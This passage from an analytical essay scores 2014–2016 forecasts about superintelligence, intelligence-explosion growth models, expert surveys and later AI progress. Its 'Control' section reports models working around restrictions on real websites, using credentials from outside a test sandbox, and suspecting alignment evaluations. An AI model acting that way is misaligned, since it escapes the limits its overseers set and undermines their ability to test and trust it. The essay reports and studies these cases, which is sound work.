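| 2 times | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| 8 times | 27 months | just under 16 months | 63 months |
| 1,024 times | 7.5 years | just under 18 months | 767 years |

All three begin with a doubling in nine months, so someone who knew only about that doubling could not tell whether a thousandfold gain would take 18 months or eight centuries.

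Bostrom's own example is slightly faster at first because people keep helping the machine. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) puts the first doubling of intelligence at 7.5 months and a thousandfold increase at 17.9 months. At 18 months the equation makes the machine's intelligence infinite. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so the equation must stop applying before then. Thorstad cites a 1960 model of the same kind that predicted an infinite world population by 2026, but population growth slowed.

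Constant resistance doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion either. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, pointed out that a savings account paying 1% interest also grows exponentially, but slowly.

### Does improvement get easier or harder?

Bostrom's case for falling resistance was partly historical. He supposed that the capacity of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) and better software. He also supposed that people had achieved this with roughly constant effort. If so, resistance must have fallen as capacity rose.

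Thorstad disputes both. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 only by greatly increasing their research effort, because each unit of research became 18 times less productive. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains.

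Thorstad also objects more generally that good ideas get harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and machines that took over the work would face the harder ones that remain.

The best reply is that the researchers would be improving too. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability a machine gains by using its thinking to improve itself. If a smarter machine also earns money for more chips and runs more copies of itself, effort might grow with the square of its intelligence. Even if resistance then rises in proportion to intelligence, the rate of improvement is proportional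 to I² ÷ I, or I, so growth is exponential again. Rising resistance therefore refutes Bostrom only if it rises fast enough compared with effort, and nobody has measured either.

Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly objected to Bostrom that slower processes would soon limit the gains from faster thinking. Experiments take time, and so does building a chip factory or a power station.

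Benthall tried to show that one essential skill, prediction, has built-in limits. Once a program calculates perfectly, it can't become more accurate, and it can't run faster than its hardware allows. It also can't improve its starting assumptions without data from outside. Benthall concluded that purely internal self-improvement was a poor reason for alarm and that people should worry more about who controls data. But growth that must end somewhere could still end far above human level, and a machine that can buy chips and collect data avoids the hardware and data limits. Benthall also wrote that Bostrom didn't mention rising resistance to improvement, although according to Grace's summary, Bostrom expected diminishing returns from several methods, including better diets and brain emulation.

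One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting a sudden jump in machine intelligence has already failed. He thought that a human-level machine might read the whole internet and quickly become much better. A commenter on Grace's guide asked why its builders wouldn't have used the internet earlier, to get the machine to human level. Developers did train language models on much of the internet's text while the models were still far worse than people at most jobs, so that gain is no longer available for a later jump.

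### The warnings in their authors' words

Hawking gave a short version of the growth argument to the BBC on 2 December 2014. He said that full AI would take off by itself and "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded". He warned that this could "spell the end of the human race" but didn't say how likely that was.

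Musk was the only one of the famous figures to give a short deadline. His November 2014 comment on the website Edge soon disappeared, but International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* quotes it. He wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe", or "10 years at most", and said he didn't mean narrow AI, which does one kind of task. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* had a headline about killer robots arriving within five years, although that passage doesn't mention robots. A longer copy of the comment, in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, shows that Musk thought the leading AI companies recognised the danger but believed they could "shape and control the digital superintelligences".

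Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, expected slower progress. Answering questions on Reddit on 28 January 2015, he said he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to do many jobs first without being superintelligent, which he thought would be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he predicted, their intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern".

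In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which they asked when machines would be able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They called this high-level machine intelligence. The 2016 survey used the same name for a much higher bar, doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. The median answers in Müller and Bostrom's poll were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

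Müller and Bostrom sent the questions to 549 people in four groups and got 170 replies. About two-thirds of these came from people who had attended conferences that one of the two had organised, and who may have been unusually interested in the subject. The most cited AI researchers, of whom 29 replied, gave 2050 as the year by which the chance would reach 50%.

In May 2016, Open Philanthropy estimated a probability of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years (Karnofsky, 2016, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Transformative AI meant AI that would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Two of Karnofsky's more concrete tests were whether AI could, unaided, do the work of human scientists in developing a technology of that importance, and whether it could do the work behind most full-time jobs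 at a cost similar to that of human workers.

Karnofsky was unusually open about how weak the evidence was. He distrusted the expert surveys because respondents seemed to answer off the cuff, and he relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, including Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic.

### What the sceptics said

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese web company Baidu, said in early 2015 that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars, according to Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. He said such AI might come "hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands", and that he didn't know how to work on it productively. On 9 March 2016 he repeated the comparison at a conference and said he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one, according to Fortune (2016).

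The roboticist Rodney Brooks advised people to "relax" in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). *Human-level AI always 25 years away* (Wei, 2014) reprints his main prediction, that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Brooks thought people had confused progress in one part of AI, such as recognising a cat in a picture, with progress towards a machine that has feelings and a will of its own.

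Brooks described the AI of 2014 well, and MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) praised him for correcting common myths about it. But MIRI complained that people were debating their associations with the word "AI", and that few were discussing Bostrom's claims. Bostrom's side argued that a machine could be dangerous without being malevolent or conscious, because it might cause harm by pursuing a badly specified goal too effectively for its makers to stop it.

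Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with a poll. In March 2016 he had one question sent to 193 fellows of the main American association of AI researchers, and 80 replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019). It asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", as Bostrom defined it. The table converts the ranges of years in the answers into dates:

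| Expected arrival | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| By March 2026 | 0% |
| Between March 2026 and March 2041 | 7.5% |
| After March 2041 | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and published the poll results in September as evidence that few experts saw a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni hadn't asked about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll and was still worried. He and Dafoe suggested that one could equally well report that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They also quoted Bostrom's statement that his argument didn't depend on AI being "on the threshold of a big breakthrough".

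Dafoe and Russell win this exchange, because a danger can be both distant and serious. Their other evidence was weaker. They wrote that more than half of the most cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome, but with 29 replies, "more than half" could mean 15 people. They also recalled that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. People remember that story because Rutherford was so badly wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often experts are wrong.

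*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the first report from Stanford University's long-running study of AI, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" in September 2016. It added that nobody had built machines that could sustain long-term goals of their own, or was likely to in the near future. This position is narrower than Ng's and Brooks's claims and easier to defend.

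### Timing

None of Etzioni's 80 respondents expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right. By March 2026 no machine was far better than the best human minds in nearly every field. The forecast deserves only modest credit, since even Bostrom thought expert surveys gave too little weight to late dates. The earliest deadline among the other answers is March 2041.

The ten-year period in Musk's prediction ended in November 2024. The prediction failed if he meant that a general AI would do serious harm by then, but if he meant only that there would be a risk of harm, no event could have contradicted it.

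Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do most professions by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Machines still couldn't in December 2026, partly because so many professions involve physical work, but this is compatible with the 10% estimate. Open Philanthropy has since restated the deadline for its own forecast as 2036. AI has met neither of Karnofsky's two tests, and one more decade can't show whether "at least 10%" was a good estimate, because an event with a 10% or even a 40% chance could easily not happen.

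Brooks's and Ng's forecasts extend centuries ahead and will fail only if AI of the kind they had in mind arrives sooner. Fewer people now agree with them, because the dates people predict have moved closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models, found that prediction markets and models based on computing power place the arrival of AI able to do most economically valuable work in the 2030s.

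Others still expect a long wait. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, 76% of 475 researchers thought in March 2025 that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. They answered before the mathematical results of autumn 2026, but some people remained unconvinced afterwards. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Patel had changed his mind two weeks earlier, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years.

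### Speed after human level

Bostrom's claim about speed can't be scored yet, because the takeoff he describes starts when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence. The experts he polled were less confident than he was. They gave a median 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 75% chance within 30 years. The most cited researchers gave 5% and 50%. His poll therefore offers little support for a fast takeoff, though it doesn't rule out a moderate one lasting several years.

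The process that Bostrom described has begun in a limited form. By late 2026 AI wrote most of the code at the leading laboratories and did a growing share of their research, whereas in 2014 it contributed almost nothing to its own design. Sarma and colleagues consider the automation of AI research the best early sign of sudden gains. They suggest that anyone who assumes a long wait should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research or can complete software projects of several weeks by itself.

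The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the share of research it does. Suppose programming takes 40% of a research team's time, and running experiments, interpreting them and choosing the next ones take the other 60%. If AI made programming instantaneous, the team would work 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). For the team to work ten times as fast, AI would have to make 90% of the work instantaneous. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it, but these weaknesses would matter in any research team.

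It is also hard to tell from recent progress whether resistance is falling. Effort has grown enormously, and much of the growth has come from outside the machines, as money, people and chips. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. When effort grows this quickly, progress can be fast whether resistance is falling, constant or rising. To tell which, researchers would need to know how much progress each unit of effort brought, and whether AI's own share of the effort was close to half.

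The people who run the laboratories take the process seriously. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This makes sense only if each model speeds up work on its successor.

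Their calls are good evidence of what these leaders fear, but weaker evidence that an explosion is close. The leaders see internal results that outsiders don't, but new rules could protect their companies from competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Erdil, who has no laboratory to protect, estimated about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would lead to AI better than any human expert before 2029.

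### Control

The warnings of 2014 were about machines far more intelligent than people, which nobody has built. But current systems can show whether developers know how to keep AI within limits, and in 2026 developers often didn't know how.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether AI behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal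 safety tests, WSJ reports*.

These cases support Bostrom's view that control is a hard technical problem and weaken Ng's argument that nobody could work on it productively. But Ng was talking about 2015, and useful tests on the models of 2026 don't prove that anyone could have done much eleven years earlier. These events also didn't require runaway intelligence, since a system can get around a restriction without having improved itself. People were still able to find the problem, restrict access or cancel a release.

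In November, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic had tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. More capable models aren't necessarily less obedient, contrary to the simplest version of the warnings.

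The tests themselves are becoming harder to trust. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The tests therefore mainly show how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested. It may behave equally well when it doesn't, but if it almost always suspects a test, the institute has few cases to compare.

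This part of the 2014 argument has held up best. If people can't reliably check a system that is weaker than they are in many ways, they have little reason to expect that checking a stronger one will be easy, although this is still an inference about machines that don't exist.

### Catastrophe

No AI has come close to ending humanity, but none of these predictions said one would by 2026. Hawking said only that it could happen, and the survey answers apply only if high-level machine intelligence is developed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a mean 18% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe. Those who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave 24%, and the most cited researchers gave 8%. In the 2016 survey, the median researcher gave 5%, according to AI Impacts.

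These figures will be almost impossible to score. If such machines arrive and all goes badly, nobody will be left to score them. If all goes well, a 5% estimate gets a Brier score of 0.003 and an 18% estimate gets 0.03. Both scores are excellent, and a single good outcome is little evidence of which estimate was better.

In Bostrom's argument, a fast takeoff lets one project gain a decisive lead before anyone can react. Thorstad argues that slower growth leaves time for rivals to catch up and for people to learn from failures, so a catastrophe would need another explanation. Some researchers have offered explanations in which AI gains power through hacking, money and social influence, without an intelligence explosion. Thorstad doesn't think they have shown that this would be enough to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A convincing refutation of the 18-month equation would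 therefore address only part of the warning, but it would remove the reason for thinking that people would get only one chance.

### The marks

Predictions stated as probabilities are scored below as probabilities, without converting them to a yes or a no. "Near future" in the Stanford report means up to five years.

| Claim | Source and date | Deadline | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
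| **Timing** | | | | |
| Superintelligence will not arrive within ten years | All 80 respondents to Etzioni's poll, March 2016 | March 2026 | It had not arrived | Came true |
| It will take more than 25 years or never come | 92.5% of the same respondents | March 2041 | It had not arrived by December 2026 | Not yet due |
| General AI does something seriously dangerous within ten years at most | Musk, November 2014 | November 2024 | No known case of serious harm by a general AI | Did not come true |
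| 50% chance of machines that can do most professions | Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–2013 | 2040 | Machines could not do so by December 2026 | Not yet due |
| At least a 10% chance of transformative AI | Karnofsky, May 2016 | 2036 | AI had met neither of the two tests by December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Machines with lasting goals of their own are unlikely in the near future | Stanford panel, September 2016 | September 2021 | No known machine of this kind by then | Came true |
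| No malevolent AI for a few hundred years | Brooks, November 2014 | About 2300 | None by December 2026 | Not yet due |
| **Speed** | | | | |
| Machines go from human level to superintelligence within years at most | Bostrom, 2014 | Years after human level | AI helps with AI research, but has not reached human level in general | Not yet due |
| 75% chance that this takes no more than 30 years | Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–2013 | 30 years after high-level machine intelligence | The period has not begun | Not yet due |
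| **Control** | | | | |
| People struggle to control superintelligence | Bostrom, 2014 | When it exists | Developers had trouble controlling weaker systems in 2026 | Not yet due |
| Evil AI is too far away to work on productively | Ng, early 2015 | None | Laboratories now test for loss of control; what was possible in 2015 is unclear | Cannot be judged |
| **Catastrophe** | | | | |
| Full AI could end the human race | Hawking, December 2014 | None | No event could contradict "could" | Cannot be judged |

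## Which errors recur among optimists, the alarmed and the sceptics

This section counts the marks together to see whether forecasters share habits, and the result depends partly on the counting method. The tables above have 61 rows, but several repeat a prediction with a different deadline or threshold, and two describe later programmes for comparison. Merging the duplicates and dropping those two leaves 49 claims, a few of them from just outside 2014–2016.

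Many people held views from more than one camp, so the count groups statements rather than people. Optimistic statements predict something useful, alarmed ones predict something dangerous, and sceptical ones predict that something will not arrive soon. Forecasts of a ban on autonomous weapons count as alarmed because the alarmed wanted one. The claims also fall into three kinds: capability claims, about what machines can do; use claims, about what people will build, buy or field; and effect claims, about what follows for war, politics, science or human life.

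Twelve of the 49 claims have a disputed result. Strict marking uses the early deadline and the literal wording, and counts "partly came true" as a failure. It also counts Human Rights Watch's prediction as a failure because it put the arrival of autonomous weapons at least seven years too late. Lenient marking uses the late deadline and the milder reading, and counts "partly came true" as a success. "Open" covers claims that are not yet due or that nobody can judge.

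| Group | Kind of claim | Claims | Strict: true / false / open | Lenient: true / false / open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | Capability | 13 | 4 / 3 / 6 | 7 / 1 / 5 |
| Optimists | Use | 6 | 1 / 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 4 |
| Optimists | Effect | 6 | 0 / 4 / 2 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| Alarmed | Capability | 5 | 2 / 1 / 2 | 3 / 0 / 2 |
| Alarmed | Use | 2 | 0 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 2 |
| Alarmed | Effect | 10 | 0 / 4 / 6 | 2 / 0 / 8 |
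| Sceptics | Capability | 7 | 2 / 1 / 4 | 2 / 1 / 4 |
| All | | 49 | 9 / 16 / 24 | 16 / 5 / 28 |

Excluding open claims, the forecasters were right 36% of the time under strict marking and 76% under lenient marking, so no overall figure for their accuracy means much. The ranking of the groups also depends on the marking. Under strict marking, the sceptics come first, with two out of three right, and the alarmed come last, with two out of eight. Under lenient marking, the alarmed get five out of five.

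Capability claims did better than claims about use and effects, a difference that holds under both strict marking (8 out of 13 against 1 out of 12) and lenient marking (12 out of 14 against 4 out of 7). Randomly reassigning the same successes and failures would produce a gap at least this wide less than 1% of the time under strict marking, but about 18% of the time under lenient marking. Even these figures overstate the evidence, because the claims aren't independent. The July 2015 letter and the 2016 survey together supply 12 of the 49 claims.

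The other stable result is that about half the claims are still undecided. This affects the alarmed most, with six or eight of their ten effect claims undecided.

The 49 predictions scored here are also famous ones, not a random sample. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from a small website called the AI Forecast Ledger, logs "the loudest public predictions about AI". By August 2026, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true. Loud predictions are probably bolder than average, so the way predictions are selected can greatly affect the results. Neither set can show how well forecasters did in general.

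### Is a demonstration close to fielding?

Two claims that failed under both markings fit this suspicion. Drone swarms had not convincingly reached combat by 2019, three years after 103 drones flew together over California. IBM's Watson did well in a test on old papers but led to no known major discovery. The laundry forecast is a weaker example, since robots could fold cloth long before they could do it at a shop worker's speed.

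The mistake is much older than 2014. Muehlhauser (2016), in a second review for Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article that called it the "first-step fallacy", the belief that a simple working program is a first step towards real machine intelligence. The computer scientist Danny Hillis remembered the same mistake at MIT in the 1970s, where simple demonstrations "turned out to be just that" once people tried the methods on larger problems.

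Some cases count against this suspicion. AI guidance for drones went from limited to common use in Ukraine in about a year, and OpenAI released ChatGPT straight to the public. Software costs little to copy, and an army at war will put up with faults that would end a peacetime programme. The suspicion therefore holds best for machines that somebody has to build, pay for and repair in peacetime. Even there the evidence is thin, because the outcomes of several demonstrations never became public.

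### Did forecasters expect a few costly machines?

Some planners favoured large, expensive machines. Russia worked for years on a robotic tank, and the US Navy repeatedly turned underwater drones into large projects that it later cancelled. But most of the prominent forecasters expected the opposite. The July letter's signatories predicted cheap mass production, the Defense Science Board described attacks by large numbers of crude drones, and Scharre's report on swarms was partly an argument for greater numbers.

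They underestimated the scale of drone production. In July 2026 a NATO deputy commander said that Ukraine would build 5 million drones that year (Novelly, 2026, *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how*). At that rate, Ukrainian factories would need less than two hours to build the 1,000 Perdix drones that the Pentagon wanted in 2017. The suspected error describes a few procurement offices but not the public debate.

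### Ability, use and harm in one sentence

The best support for this suspicion is in the main table, where claims about what AI would be able to do scored better than claims about what would follow. The July letter started with a sound prediction that autonomous weapons would become feasible, then predicted an arms race, mass production and a black market. A reader who checked the first prediction and found it convincing might well have trusted the rest.

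In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as missed. It has the same fault, because it treats an ability as enough to replace a profession. Even if software could read scans as well as radiologists, they would become obsolete only if hospitals, insurers and regulators accepted the software and radiologists did nothing else of value.

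Sarma and colleagues separate technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society, and attribute part of the disagreement about advanced AI to people forecasting different stages. The stages suggest an order, but events since 2014 didn't always follow it. Armed groups got piloted drones without waiting for autonomous ones. In Gaza and Iran, the main worry became software that recommends targets to people. In both cases, much of the harm the alarmed had feared came from simpler machines than they had described, so someone watching only for the predicted ability would have missed it.

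### Are forecasts about information more accurate?

Kott and Perconti found that military forecasts from the 1990s were clearly more accurate about information than about physical things, and an older study of forecasts for the year 2000 found much the same. The 2016 survey of AI researchers doesn't show this pattern. Under strict marking, its six scored tasks in language, code and mathematics have an average Brier score of 0.37, the same as its three physical tasks. Under lenient marking, the information tasks score worse, at 0.52.

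AI did improve faster at information tasks than at physical ones. Researchers underestimated its progress on information tasks, most of all in mathematics, but their forecast of how many physical tasks it could do was within half a task of the actual number.

The studies may disagree because they count different mistakes. Kott and Perconti's forecasters mostly predicted that a technology would exist by 2020, and such a forecast counted as correct however early the technology arrived. In a fast-moving field, nearly every prediction of this kind eventually comes true. The Brier score also penalises people who thought something unlikely when it was about to happen. Forecasts about information may therefore have seemed more accurate largely because information technology advances quickly. Nine tasks are too few to prove this, but they are enough to reject the claim that every kind of forecast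 is more reliable when it concerns information.

### From "not soon" to "not for decades"

The sceptics did well on short-term predictions. Etzioni's respondents were right that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years, and the Stanford panel was right that machines with lasting goals of their own would not appear soon. The sceptics' longer-term claims, with dates from 2041 to about 2300, are still open, so the 49 claims are not enough to tell whether sceptics go wrong by extending sound short-term forecasts too far.

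*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes an older case among the five predictions it studies. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of the day. He was right that optimism would fade, that ambiguity in language would defeat the existing programs, and that people recognise objects in ways those programs didn't. But he also suggested that digital computers were close to their limit. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that he was often right for the right reasons, but that he pushed his predictions to extremes and failed to foresee new methods that would get around the problems he had found.

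Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was sceptical without doing this. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying in 1963 that he expected little from simulated nerve networks for a decade or two, unless there was "a genuine break-through" in knowledge of the brain. Shannon limited his doubt to one method and one period, and he named a development that would change his mind.

In a striking recent example, the median forecast among more than 1,000 mainstream researchers surveyed in December 2024 was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI published an AI solution to one, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026. The researchers had good reason to doubt that the systems of 2024 could solve such a problem, but much less reason to expect the same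 weakness in the systems of the next thirty years.

### Politics and war

Kott and Perconti wanted people to forecast technology separately from political and military events. That is sensible if somebody also forecasts those events, but hardly anybody did in the debate of 2014–2016. The Popular Science writer expected growing support to produce a ban and overlooked the rule that let a single state block one. None of the 49 claims is about a long war between two industrial states, although such a war determined which drones armies bought, how many, and how soon they needed software to get past jamming.

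Some predictions did account for politics or war. The July letter's prediction of an arms race depended on what a major power did, and Scharre allowed for jamming.

Better forecasts of war might have been hard to make anyway. In *Betting on blue*, a paper for the NATO Defense College, Connable (2026) argues that the methods and data for forecasting land warfare are still inadequate, and that NATO may buy the wrong equipment as a result. Forecasters in 2015 couldn't have been expected to name the date of an invasion, but they could have given one estimate for peace and another for a long war. The long-war estimate would have been much nearer to the 2026 figures.

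### Developments that the forecasters missed

The scoring does not penalise forecasters for developments they did not mention, so these need a separate list. Anyone compiling it in 2026 already knows what became important, and another author might choose differently.

| Development | Nearest prediction | What was missing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Language models that do many kinds of work | The 2016 survey's separate questions on essays, translation and code; the reading machines of DARPA and IBM | One system that learns all these skills from text |
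| Piloted attack drones by the million | The July letter's comparison with the Kalashnikov; the Defense Science Board's mass attack | The pilots, and the scale |
| Software that recommends thousands of targets to people | Work's human–machine teams; Scharre's warning about trust in software | The volume of targets |
| AI proofs of famous mathematical problems | Kitano's challenge for 2050; the survey's date of 2066 for top theorems | A date within the next ten years or so |

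Language models were the most serious omission, because they affected so many other forecasts. The 2016 survey listed writing an essay, translating and writing a sorting program as separate tasks, each with its own date, but language models could later do all three. When one advance decides many questions, a forecaster who misses it makes many errors at once, and one who happens to allow for it looks highly skilled. The survey's 32 tasks therefore amount to far fewer than 32 independent tests.

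Shannon described this difficulty in 1963. He thought people extrapolate in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, and that they can't foresee its sudden changes in kind. For example, they predict faster trains but dismiss aeroplanes as fanciful.

### What researchers already knew about forecast errors

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) had already reported discouraging findings about AI forecasts before the predictions of 2014–2016 were made. It used a database of 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the middle of any range. The experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

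Some people suspected that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions and found that only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the idea.

They concluded that expertise added nothing to predictions of dates. The data supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because if experts disagree by fifty years, most of them must be wrong, but a few could still be right for good reasons, and most of the dates had not yet passed. Muehlhauser also found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in a collection from the same project came from three sources: early AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and one series of interviews. The 49 claims here don't settle whether expertise helps either, since famous outsiders such as Hawking made claims that nobody can judge.

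Armstrong and Sotala distinguished grind from insight. Grind is steady work along a known path, and people predict it fairly well. Insight needs a new idea, and nobody knows when one will come. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they took its age as a hint that a solution was probably not close. A mathematician guiding Claude proved it in November 2026, fourteen years later. The distinction may survive in a changed form, because a company that tries 4,000 problems with a model can begin to estimate how many it will solve, even though nobody can say when the model will solve a particular one.

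The two general conclusions of the 2014 case studies were that all the predictors were overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert intuition. The first fits the later record. Three of the 49 claims used the strongest wording: the arms race was "virtually inevitable", the ban was inevitable, and humans would "always" be in the loop. None has come fully true, and all three fail under strict marking. The second conclusion is harder to test because the most explicit model of the period, Bostrom's growth equation, applies to machines that don't yet exist.

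In one case study, Armstrong and colleagues examined the claim that almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself and gain resources. They thought the argument was strong evidence that an AI *could* behave this way, but found that they needed more assumptions to show that it very likely *would*. Headline writers missed the same distinction when they presented what Hawking said "could" happen as likely.

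### Would a discount for past hype have helped?

People often respond to bold claims about AI by saying that people in the field have always exaggerated. Muehlhauser examined whether this was true in September 2016 to decide whether Open Philanthropy should lower its own estimates.

He found that real hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion, guessed in 1962 that it would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994. But some of the best-known examples of hype exaggerate the original predictions. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more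 than 50. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" as a warning in 1984, when that excitement was near its peak.

The history therefore gives weak grounds for a large discount. The 2016 survey shows what one would have done. Suppose a cautious reader had halved every probability that the researchers gave for the 14 tasks scored earlier:

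| Marking | Brier score as stated | Brier score with every probability halved |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Lenient | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Halving the forecasts improves the score on laundry, Lego and, under strict marking, some of the games, but worsens it wherever AI succeeded. Overall, the strict score improves a little and the lenient score gets much worse, so the discount fails the test of helping under both.

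Claims about use and effects deserve more caution. The three that failed under both markings, on swarms, on Watson and on discoveries that save millions of lives, all expected too much too soon. Three is a small number, but the pattern agrees with the difference in the main table. A reader who doubted everything equally would have been most wrong about mathematics, where people at the time were already too doubtful.

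### Comparison with later scorings

Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of forecasts found that nearly everyone underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts did so by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

Todd was among those who underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He partly blames his tendency to project scores by adding a fixed amount. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that doubles from 2% to 4% should next double to 8%. Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue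 of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by then. This matches the pattern in the older claims, where AI's abilities advanced faster than their effects. The revenue figures fit that pattern less well because they measure use, and companies and individuals evidently adopt software much faster than navies adopt ships.

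Most forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, but one of the boldest scenarios somewhat overestimated it. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, predicted very fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work and found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Weighting each prediction equally, rather than each category, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84% for the original results.

 

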